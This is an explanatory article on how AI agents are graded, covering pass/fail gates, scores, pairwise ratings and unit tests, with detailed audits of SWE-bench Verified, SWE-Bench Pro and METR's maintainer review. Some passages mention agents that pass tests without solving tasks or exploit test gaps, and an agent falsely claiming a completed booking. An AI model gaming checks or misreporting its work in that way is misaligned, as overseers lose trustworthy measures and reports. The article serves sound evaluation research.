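# Grading AI agents: pass/fail gates, scores, pairwise comparisons and unit tests compared

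## What a grader does and the four ways of grading

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, until it stops. People use agents to repair software, answer customers, search long documents and draft reports. In an agent evaluation, the evaluator gives the agent a task, lets it act, and grades what it produced. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with rules for grading them.

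Grading was easier when most benchmarks could use an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against an answer key. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. An answer key is little help in grading an agent's work, which may be a patch, a spreadsheet or a changed database, because there are often many acceptable results and many others that are subtly wrong.

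The parts of an agent evaluation have fairly standard names, which Anthropic's guidance *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines. The *task* is a single test with its inputs and success criteria, such as booking a passenger on a particular flight. Each attempt at the task is a *trial*, and evaluators usually run several because a model seldom behaves the same way twice. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the guidance's flight-booking example, the transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

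A *grader* is the program, language model or person that judges an agent's output. If an agent says it made a booking but didn't, a grader that reads only the closing message will pass it, while one that queries the booking database will catch the failure. The grade applies to the model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model instructions and carries out its tool calls. The same model may do much better or worse in a different scaffold.

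### Sources of evidence and forms of verdict

Unit tests are a way of checking an agent's work, while pass/fail gates, scores and pairwise comparisons are forms the result can take. The common practice of listing all four as rival methods is therefore a little misleading.

Grading methods differ in where the evidence comes from and what form the verdict takes. The evidence can come from test execution, a language model (called a *judge* in this role) or people. Test execution means running code against what the agent left behind, such as unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of software) or a database query. The verdict can take three forms. A *gate* is a pass/fail condition. A *scale* gives a score with many possible values. A *comparison* identifies the better of two outputs for the same task, or records a tie.

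Any source of evidence can go with any form of verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of a company that tests new models, describes five of the combinations:

- Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets work at a command line, and a test suite passes or fails the result.
- AutomationBench-AA sets office workflows across simulated business apps, and programs compute the share of objectives that the agent completed.
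- GDP.pdf poses questions about long professional documents, and a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, all of which it must meet.
- HealthBench has a judge score replies to conversations against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.
- GDPval-AA has a panel of judges compare two agents' files for the same professional task. (The original GDPval compares AI work with an expert's.)

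Comparison by test execution is rarer. *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which models design robots that fight on a raised platform in a physics simulator. A robot loses if it touches the floor below. *CodeClash* (2025) does much the same with competing programs. The best-known case of comparison by people is *Chatbot Arena* (2024), where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

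| | Gate | Scale | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test execution | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA | ArtifactArena |
| Judge | GDP.pdf | HealthBench | GDPval-AA |
| People | – | – | Chatbot Arena |

Both blank combinations are possible. For example, a software maintainer who accepts or rejects a proposed change applies a gate, and an examiner who marks an essay out of twenty uses a scale.

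It helps to keep the two questions separate, because a complaint about one is easily mistaken for a complaint about the other. SWE-bench, which runs a project's unit tests on an agent's bug fix, records a pass or a fail. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, also runs the agent's code but records how well it performs. If SWE-bench's pass/fail results seem too coarse, the remedy might be a scale rather than a human reviewer. But a scale built on the same tests will not help if those tests check the wrong behaviour.

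Evaluators can also convert some forms of verdict into others. A threshold turns a scale into a gate. OpenAI's *Graders*, for example, describes a tool that OpenAI is retiring, which lets users attach a pass threshold to a score between 0 and 1. Subtracting one score from another gives a comparison. A comparison cannot be converted back into a score or a gate, because it gives only the *order* of two agents and not the *level* of each, meaning how good it is in absolute terms. Knowing that one report beat another does not show whether either was fit to send to a client.

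### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it would give the same verdict on the same work again, and a second grader would agree. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people and AI use together, takes both ideas from the social sciences, where they have a long history.

Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity, but it isn't enough. A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would give perfectly repeatable but worthless verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found milder versions of this bias in real use. It tested 21 judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of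 the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. Most of the newer and larger models did better. The bias was under half a percentage point for Claude Opus 4.6, though it was still about eight points for GPT-5.4.

Agreement between graders needs some care too, since graders can agree by luck. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of all work at random, without reading any of it. They will agree 82% of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

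κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If those two graders reached 85% agreement, their kappa would be 0.17. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences, Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of roughly 0.48. Many papers leave the correction out. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) reviewed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so 26 in 55 does not estimate the rate for the whole field.

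Apart from the occasional flaky test, test execution gives the same verdict on the same work every time. This consistency may make it look better than it is, because the verdicts can still be invalid. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. *Task validity* holds if an agent can succeed at the task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* holds if the grader reports success exactly when the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks the paper examines, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

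### False acceptance and false rejection

Outcome validity can fail in two directions. One is *false acceptance*, which means passing work that is wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast low-level code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated test inputs missed too many cases. They also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any job.

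*False rejection* means failing correct work, and in the results it looks the same as failure by a weak agent. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then looked into the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key gave 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. The original 42% badly understated the model's ability, but because the scaffold also changed, it is hard to say how much of the 53-point gap came from the grader.

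A little algebra shows what such errors do to a pass rate. Let p be the true share of tasks that the agent solves, a the share of wrong work that the grader accepts, and r the share of right work that it rejects. Then

observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If a grader passes 10% of wrong solutions and fails 10% of correct ones, an agent that solves half its tasks still scores 50%, because the errors cancel. An agent that solves 10% scores 18%, almost double its true rate, and one that solves 20% scores 26%. These two scores are far too high but still rank the agents correctly, only because the example gives both agents the same error rates. If one agent has learned to exploit gaps in the tests, or writes in a style that the judge favors, the ranking can be wrong too.

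A grader should pass a reference solution, which is work already known to be correct, and fail an agent that does nothing. These two checks are easy to run and catch the worst faults. Zhu and colleagues used the second to find a fault in a well-known benchmark.

### The error bar on a pass rate

Even a perfect grader leaves some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool. If n independent tasks give a pass rate of p, the standard error is

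√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it runs from about 40% to about 60%. Many published gaps between agents would fit inside that interval. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks.

If two agents' scores are independent and each has a standard error of five points, the difference between them has a standard error of about seven. When both agents attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends instead taking the difference on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. Agents tend to find the same tasks hard, and subtracting their scores cancels this shared difficulty. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from about seven points to five, without any extra runs.

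Repeating trials averages out the agent's luck on a given task but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, running four trials per task instead of one halves the variance of the average score, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten questions about the same document also carry less information than ten unrelated ones. On one reading test, accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large.

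The formula also makes results from small benchmarks look more precise than they are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that it is misleading for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and recommends Bayesian intervals or other small-sample methods instead. Many agent benchmarks are well below that size, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. None of these intervals account for mistakes by the grader. If the grader is consistently wrong in the same way, adding tasks narrows the interval around an incorrect score.

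### One success or every success

An agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Three measures deal with this:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single trial succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k trials succeed.

An agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial has a pass^3 (the chance that all three trials succeed) of 0.75³, about 42%, and a pass@3 (the chance that at least one does) of 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. Pass@k suits a programmer who needs only one working fix and can run the tests on several candidates. It is useful only to someone who can tell which of the k attempts succeeded. Pass^k is the better measure for an agent that handles refund requests, because each customer gets only one attempt and the agent needs to succeed every time.

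*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents and showed how to estimate it. Each task is run n times, and c is the number of successes. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded, C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in four trials, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. The estimates are then averaged over tasks.

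The averaging matters because tasks differ in difficulty. On the benchmark's retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. The measured pass^8 was about 25%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

An agent's reliability is separate from the grader's. A perfectly reliable grader can correctly report that an agent is erratic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' consistency and related properties, such as whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models, it found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

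Grader errors affect both measures, however, and they compound over repeated trials. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad work, independently on each trial, an agent that never succeeds will have a measured pass@10 of 40%. If the grader instead wrongly rejects 5% of good work, an agent that never fails will have a measured pass^10 of only 60%.

### Ratings from comparisons

Comparisons do not yield a pass rate. The usual summary is an *Elo rating*, a system familiar from chess. Evaluators mostly compute it with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number for strength and assumes that the gap between two numbers determines the chance of a win:

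P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's. Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A tie normally counts as half a win for each side, as in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026).

Two competitors with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. *GenAI Arena* (2024) gives the example of a 100-point gap, 1200 against 1100, where the higher-rated competitor has a win rate of about 64%. A win rate w corresponds to a gap of d = 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)) points. A 75% win rate, or odds of three to one, corresponds to a gap of 191 points, and odds of ten to one to a gap of 400. In the robot tournament of Tiwary and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's best robot had a rating of 1539 and Claude Fable 5.1's had 1310, so Astra's robot should win about 79% of the time.

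Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 to every rating leaves every predicted win rate the same. Evaluators therefore choose an *anchor*, a competitor whose rating they set by hand. Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on GDPval-AA and GPT-5.5 at 1000 on AA-Briefcase, another of its benchmarks. So a rating of 1300 on one can't be compared with a rating of 1300 on the other, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns against subtracting ratings from different arenas.

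An anchor makes a scale readable, but it shows how good an agent is only if the anchor's own quality is known. If the anchor is an expert's finished work, a rating above the anchor's means that graders tended to prefer the agent's work to the expert's. If the anchor is just another model, the ratings would look the same whether all the agents were excellent or hopeless.

The assumption of a single strength is also restrictive. If robot A reliably tips over B, B tips over C, and C tips over A, no set of ratings can reproduce the results. A ranking can still be stable, however. When Tiwary and colleagues replayed their tournament from two fresh sets of starting positions, the two rankings agreed on 201 of 210 pairs. This is good evidence that the ranking is repeatable, but replays can't show whether tipping over robots is a valid measure of engineering ability.

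### Choosing graders and combining them

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance groups graders by their source of evidence. Code-based graders include string matching, unit tests and checks on the outcome. They are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they tend to reject valid answers that their designers did not foresee. Model-based graders, or judges, can handle open-ended work and nuance, but they cost more, vary from run to run, and need calibrating against human experts. Human graders set the standard for the other two, but they are too slow and expensive for everyday use. The guidance recommends using code wherever possible, judges where code falls short, and people sparingly, mainly to check the judges.

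Most of this seems right, though "wherever possible" is risky. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. An evaluator who follows the order of preference without that check may precisely measure something slightly different from what they intended.

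A single task can have several graders. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. One grader checks that the system shows the refund as processed, another that the agent verified the customer's identity, and a judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy. The guidance lists three rules for combining such results:

- Weighted: the combined score must reach a threshold.
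- Binary: every grader must pass.
- Hybrid: a mixture of the two.

The choice of rule affects which agents pass. Suppose the refund is worth 50 points, the identity check 30 and the tone 20, with a threshold of 70. An agent that politely issues the refund without checking identity gets 70 points and passes. Under the binary rule it fails, as it should, but so does an agent that does everything else correctly in a slightly brusque tone. A sensible hybrid would make the refund and the identity check compulsory and score only the tone.

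Partial credit raises a similar choice. Anthropic favours it for tasks with several components, since an agent that finds the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. OpenAI recommends smooth scores when grades are used in training, because a gradually rising score makes it easier to detect which changes help. Neither reason applies when a customer just wants to know whether the refund arrived.

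The binary rule also requires more accurate graders. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and to pass, an answer must meet every criterion for its task. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 2% of the time, with independent errors. A flawless answer would then fail the task 23% of the time. If the score were the share of criteria met, the same judge would lower that answer's score by two percentage points on average.

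## SWE-bench: when unit tests give wrong verdicts

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark for coding agents, and it grades them entirely by running tests. The original version appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Many of its tests were unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that had each passed review by three engineers. Developers of large models then regularly reported their Verified scores with new releases. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and that others should stop too.

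### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that a project's maintainers have since dealt with. They did so by accepting a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to the code. The pull request supplies a correct answer (the reference fix) and the tests that its author added or edited to go with it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

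1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the reference fix nor the new tests.
2. The agent edits the code and submits its edits as a *patch*, a file listing the lines to add and remove.
3. The benchmark applies the patch, adds the tests from the pull request and runs two groups of tests.
4. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference fix is in. They check whether the agent dealt with the issue.
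5. The *pass-to-pass* tests, also called regression tests, pass both before and after the reference fix. They check whether the agent broke something that used to work.
6. The agent solves the task if every test in both groups passes. One failure in either group fails the whole task.

SWE-bench grades patches with a pass/fail gate, so a patch that passes 49 of 50 tests gets the same grade as an empty one.

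By construction, the tests pass the reference fix and fail an agent that does nothing. But this only shows that the tests can tell the broken program from one programmer's repair. Agents produce many other versions, which the people who wrote the tests had no reason to think about because they only wanted to confirm one particular change.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem that they raised. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone:

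- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they insisted on details of one implementation.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning that they checked for functions the issue never asked for.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code, and one of its tools draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asks for the diagrams to show the types declared in the code, for instance that an argument is a string. The reference fix does part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file imports that function by name. An agent that does the same work under another name therefore causes an import error before any tests run.

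The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. The pull request fixed this and two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues, which the task description didn't mention.

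The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Unfair tests would be more common among such tasks. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this objection in their review of test evidence, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, arguing that a sample selected by failure can show how grading goes wrong but not how often. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If the engineers judged correctly, 16% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. That is well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 after inspecting 40 of the tasks that five leading agents all failed.

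Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, later gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks (23%), which were counted as *overspecified*. In one of them, django-16667, the issue is only that a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0".

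On a separate set of tasks that human audits or agents' results had already classified, the pair of language models caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting the 23% figure for those error rates hardly changes it. But the tasks in that set were clear cases, so the pair's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked the verdicts by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the test requirements that the issues left open, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, all from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed. Weakening any test accounts for part of this, since 29% of the failed patches passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. If every newly passing patch were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would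 change rank. The paper rightly presents these gains as an upper bound.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) suggests that missing information explains many of the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 85.0% of Verified tasks unaided and 88.2% when told which functions and files to change. With a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the new code must do, it passed between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the specification language. The specifications drew on the hidden tests as well as the issues. The model could therefore write the code for most of the tasks it had been failing once it was given the requirements that the tests check.

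### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In the February audit, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks in several programming languages. Pro's builders had tried to fix unfair tests by adding lists of requirements and function names to the task descriptions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Aggarwal and Hu's bibliography dates to July 2026, reports how well this worked.

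An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks, their tests and agents' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both would have missed any flaws in them.

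The flaws were of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the description does not give, as in pylint-4551.
- Underspecified descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer, as in sympy-18199.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point the agent toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

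OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro. It named no replacement, and called instead for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

The longer descriptions apparently did not solve the problem. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks for overspecified tests alone, compared with 23% on Verified. This comparison is tentative because the researchers had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often the judges wrongly flagged tasks there.

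### How a model can pass a broken task

Frontier models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro's public tasks in eight months. The second figure matches Claude Mythos 5's score in a table published by R&D World (2026). If 30% of the tasks are broken, Mythos 5 must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because solving every sound task would give it only 70%. In the same table, it scored 95.5% on Verified, which means it failed about 22 tasks. Even if all 22 were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found flawed, the model passed about 60 of the flawed tasks.

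OpenAI does not explain the 80.3%, so any account of it is partly inference. Lenient tests seem to explain only some of the model's passes on broken tasks, though they are the simplest explanation because "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. By the engineers' count, the model must have earned at least 14.4 points on broken tasks, but low coverage was the main complaint for only 9.4% of the benchmark. By the agents' count, the figures are 7.7 points and 4.1%. Unless the reviewers missed many lenient tests, the model also passed some tasks whose tests should have rejected most correct fixes.

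It may have done so by luck, or something close to luck. A strict test rejects a correct fix only if the fix differs from the reference in the detail that the test checks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks on which nearly all top agents succeed, even though the tests require details such as an exact error message or list order. Agents often seem to make the same choices as the original programmer. Some of this could be good judgment, since a project's existing code may suggest the expected name or format.

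The other possibility is that models have memorized the fixes. The projects are public and AI developers train on public code, so a model may have seen the answers, a problem known as *contamination*. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for django-14725, for example, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, a web framework, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

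OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the reference fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. Contamination is a weaker explanation for the scores on Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix.

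Wu and colleagues point out that contamination and bad tests are separate faults. A new, uncontaminated task can still have weak tests. Even excellent tests can correctly pass a patch that the model has memorized, but that verdict is poor evidence of the agent's ability. The two faults also make each other worse. If the tests require a name that nobody could guess, a model that has read the project's later history has an advantage over a more capable model that hasn't.

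Agents also sometimes pass tests without solving the task. According to The Decoder, this is why Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in June 2026. The change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

### Wrong patches that pass

False acceptances are harder to find than false rejections. A developer puzzled by an agent's failure is likely to look into it, but someone has to write or run more tests to find the false acceptances among its successes.

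Some wrong verdicts have mundane causes. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, not the whole test suite. Wang, Pradel and Liu (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025) ran the whole suite on 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, and 68 (7.8%) failed. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points, though their order stayed the same. The benchmark can also record results wrongly, because it extracts them from a log with pattern-matching code. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) found that this code mishandled test names that ran over two lines. After repairing it, they identified 79 wrong patches on Verified that had counted as passes.

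The larger problem is tests that check too little. In seaborn-3010, a function that fits curves to data must handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test only covers data with missing values in both. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if their lengths differed, so it passed the test but crashed when only x had a missing value. *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write additional tests that catch such cases. The new tests showed that 26 Verified tasks had inadequate tests, and rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks. Together with the log repairs, they caused 11 ranking changes on the leaderboard, including a tie for first place.

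*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, searched much harder. It had a model write wrong but plausible patches that pass the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. It regraded 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions to Verified and rejected 2,184 (19.8%). Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all 30 submissions changed rank. The leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

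The fall in scores doesn't by itself show that the rejected patches were wrong, because when every test must pass, adding tests can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. The study had the same difficulty as the original benchmark in judging patches. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 tasks required peculiarities of the reference fix, and they rewrote those tests before reporting the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections and an average fall of 11.2 points, which is probably the safer estimate.

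Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In django-10973, the issue asks for a change in how Django passes a password to a database program. The reference fix converts the password to text first. A new test rejected 25 patches that skip this step, because they fail if someone has stored the password as a number. This is a weakness in the patches, but it is less clear that they failed to resolve the issue.

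To measure how common such doubtful cases are, Wang and colleagues generated tests to find any difference in behavior between a passing patch and the reference fix. They found a difference for 260 of their 877 patches. They inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, but could not decide about the other 51.

The most dramatic figure in the literature comes from Ma and colleagues, who had a model write tests to distinguish Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches from the reference fixes. With these tests, Opus's score on Verified fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. That drop of 26.8 percentage points means that 134 of the 425 passing patches, nearly a third, were reclassified as wrong. But Ma and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if it failed any test that the reference fix passed. Some of those differences would presumably be harmless, so a third is better read as an upper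 limit on false acceptances than as an estimate.

The one estimate of both kinds of error for Pro is reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, drew 30 tasks at random from Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the patches independently. Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in this result, and the language model may have misjudged some patches.

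### What the errors do to a score

Suppose that a benchmark's tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 15% of wrong ones. An agent that truly solves 80% of the tasks will score

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.75

and an agent that truly solves 60% will score

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60

The weaker agent's score is right only because it loses six points to false rejections and gains six from false acceptances. More of the stronger agent's work is correct, so it loses more points to false rejections and gains fewer from false acceptances, which makes its score five points too low. The measured gap between the agents is therefore 15 points instead of 20. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.75 here. An evaluator would need about 1.8 times as many tasks to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

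When the tests' error rates differ between agents, a weaker agent can outscore a stronger one. A third agent that truly solves 65% of the tasks would score 63.75% at the error rates above. The 60% agent would score 64.8% if it had memorized the details that strict tests require, so that the tests rejected only 2% of its correct patches.

Datacurve's estimates for Pro suggest that error rates vary in practice. If Pro's tests rejected 24% of every agent's correct patches, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, but Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. The sample of 30 tasks may have been unrepresentative, Datacurve may have calculated its percentages as a share of something other than correct patches, or newer models may match the strict tests more often than the ten configurations in the sample did.

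On Verified, loosening the strict tests would raise the top 30 scores by a median of up to 9 points, while strengthening the weak ones lowered them by 11 to 15 points on average. Because these corrections go in opposite directions, a typical score may be more accurate than either study alone suggests. The rankings don't benefit in the same way, because each correction changed almost every submission's rank.

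### When test verdicts deserve trust

First, the task description or the project's visible conventions should determine everything the tests check. This is now fairly easy to verify, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges needed only the description and the tests. A benchmark's builder could then add any missing requirement to the description instead of loosening the test.

The tests should also have faced patches other than the reference fix, including correct ones that work differently and wrong ones that look plausible. This is a much higher standard than telling broken code from repaired code. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark of 619 tasks on which models write the tests. The best configuration told the broken program from the repaired one on 59% of tasks, but it also sorted every sample patch correctly on only 9%. (The labels for the sample patches came from existing benchmark tests, so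 they contain some errors of their own.)

Fixing contamination instead requires new tasks whose solutions have never been public. DeepSWE tries to meet all of these conditions. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI benchmarks, its 113 tasks are original, the agents work without internet access, and the hand-written tests check observable behavior instead of a particular implementation. *Veritas* (2026) still found gaps in the tests by deleting one block of changes at a time from the reference solution for each of 106 tasks. On 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions got full marks. Some of the deleted blocks may not have mattered much, but a third of the tasks is a lot for a benchmark with a reported false acceptance rate of 0.3%.

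Even good tests cover only the behavior someone thought to test, and a project's maintainers might not merge a patch that passes them all.

The larger the difference between two scores, the more grading error is tolerable. On Verified, Mythos 5 leads its predecessor, Mythos Preview, by 1.6 points, or eight tasks. At least 82 tasks in that benchmark are flawed, so it would be unwise to conclude anything from the lead. On Pro, broken tasks can't fully explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Even if models went from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would explain at most 34 of the 57 points. At least 23 points would still come from tasks in which the reviewers did not confirm a fault.

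## METR's maintainer review: code that passes its tests but would not be merged

The people who maintain an open-source project don't accept every change that works. They will have to live with the code, so they also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers whether they would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) reports that they would turn away roughly half, even after a correction for the reviewers' own inconsistency. ("PR" is short for pull request, and to merge one into "main" is to add it to the project's official code.)

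### The 2025 comparison

METR had already tried a smaller version of this comparison, reported in its *Research Update* (2025), on 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. Human maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

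| Fault | 11 PRs that failed the tests | 4 PRs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The pull requests that passed were much more likely to have the core function right, but the other faults were about as common in both groups. Only four pull requests passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points and the table can't support finer comparisons. When METR posted the results on the forum LessWrong, one author cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

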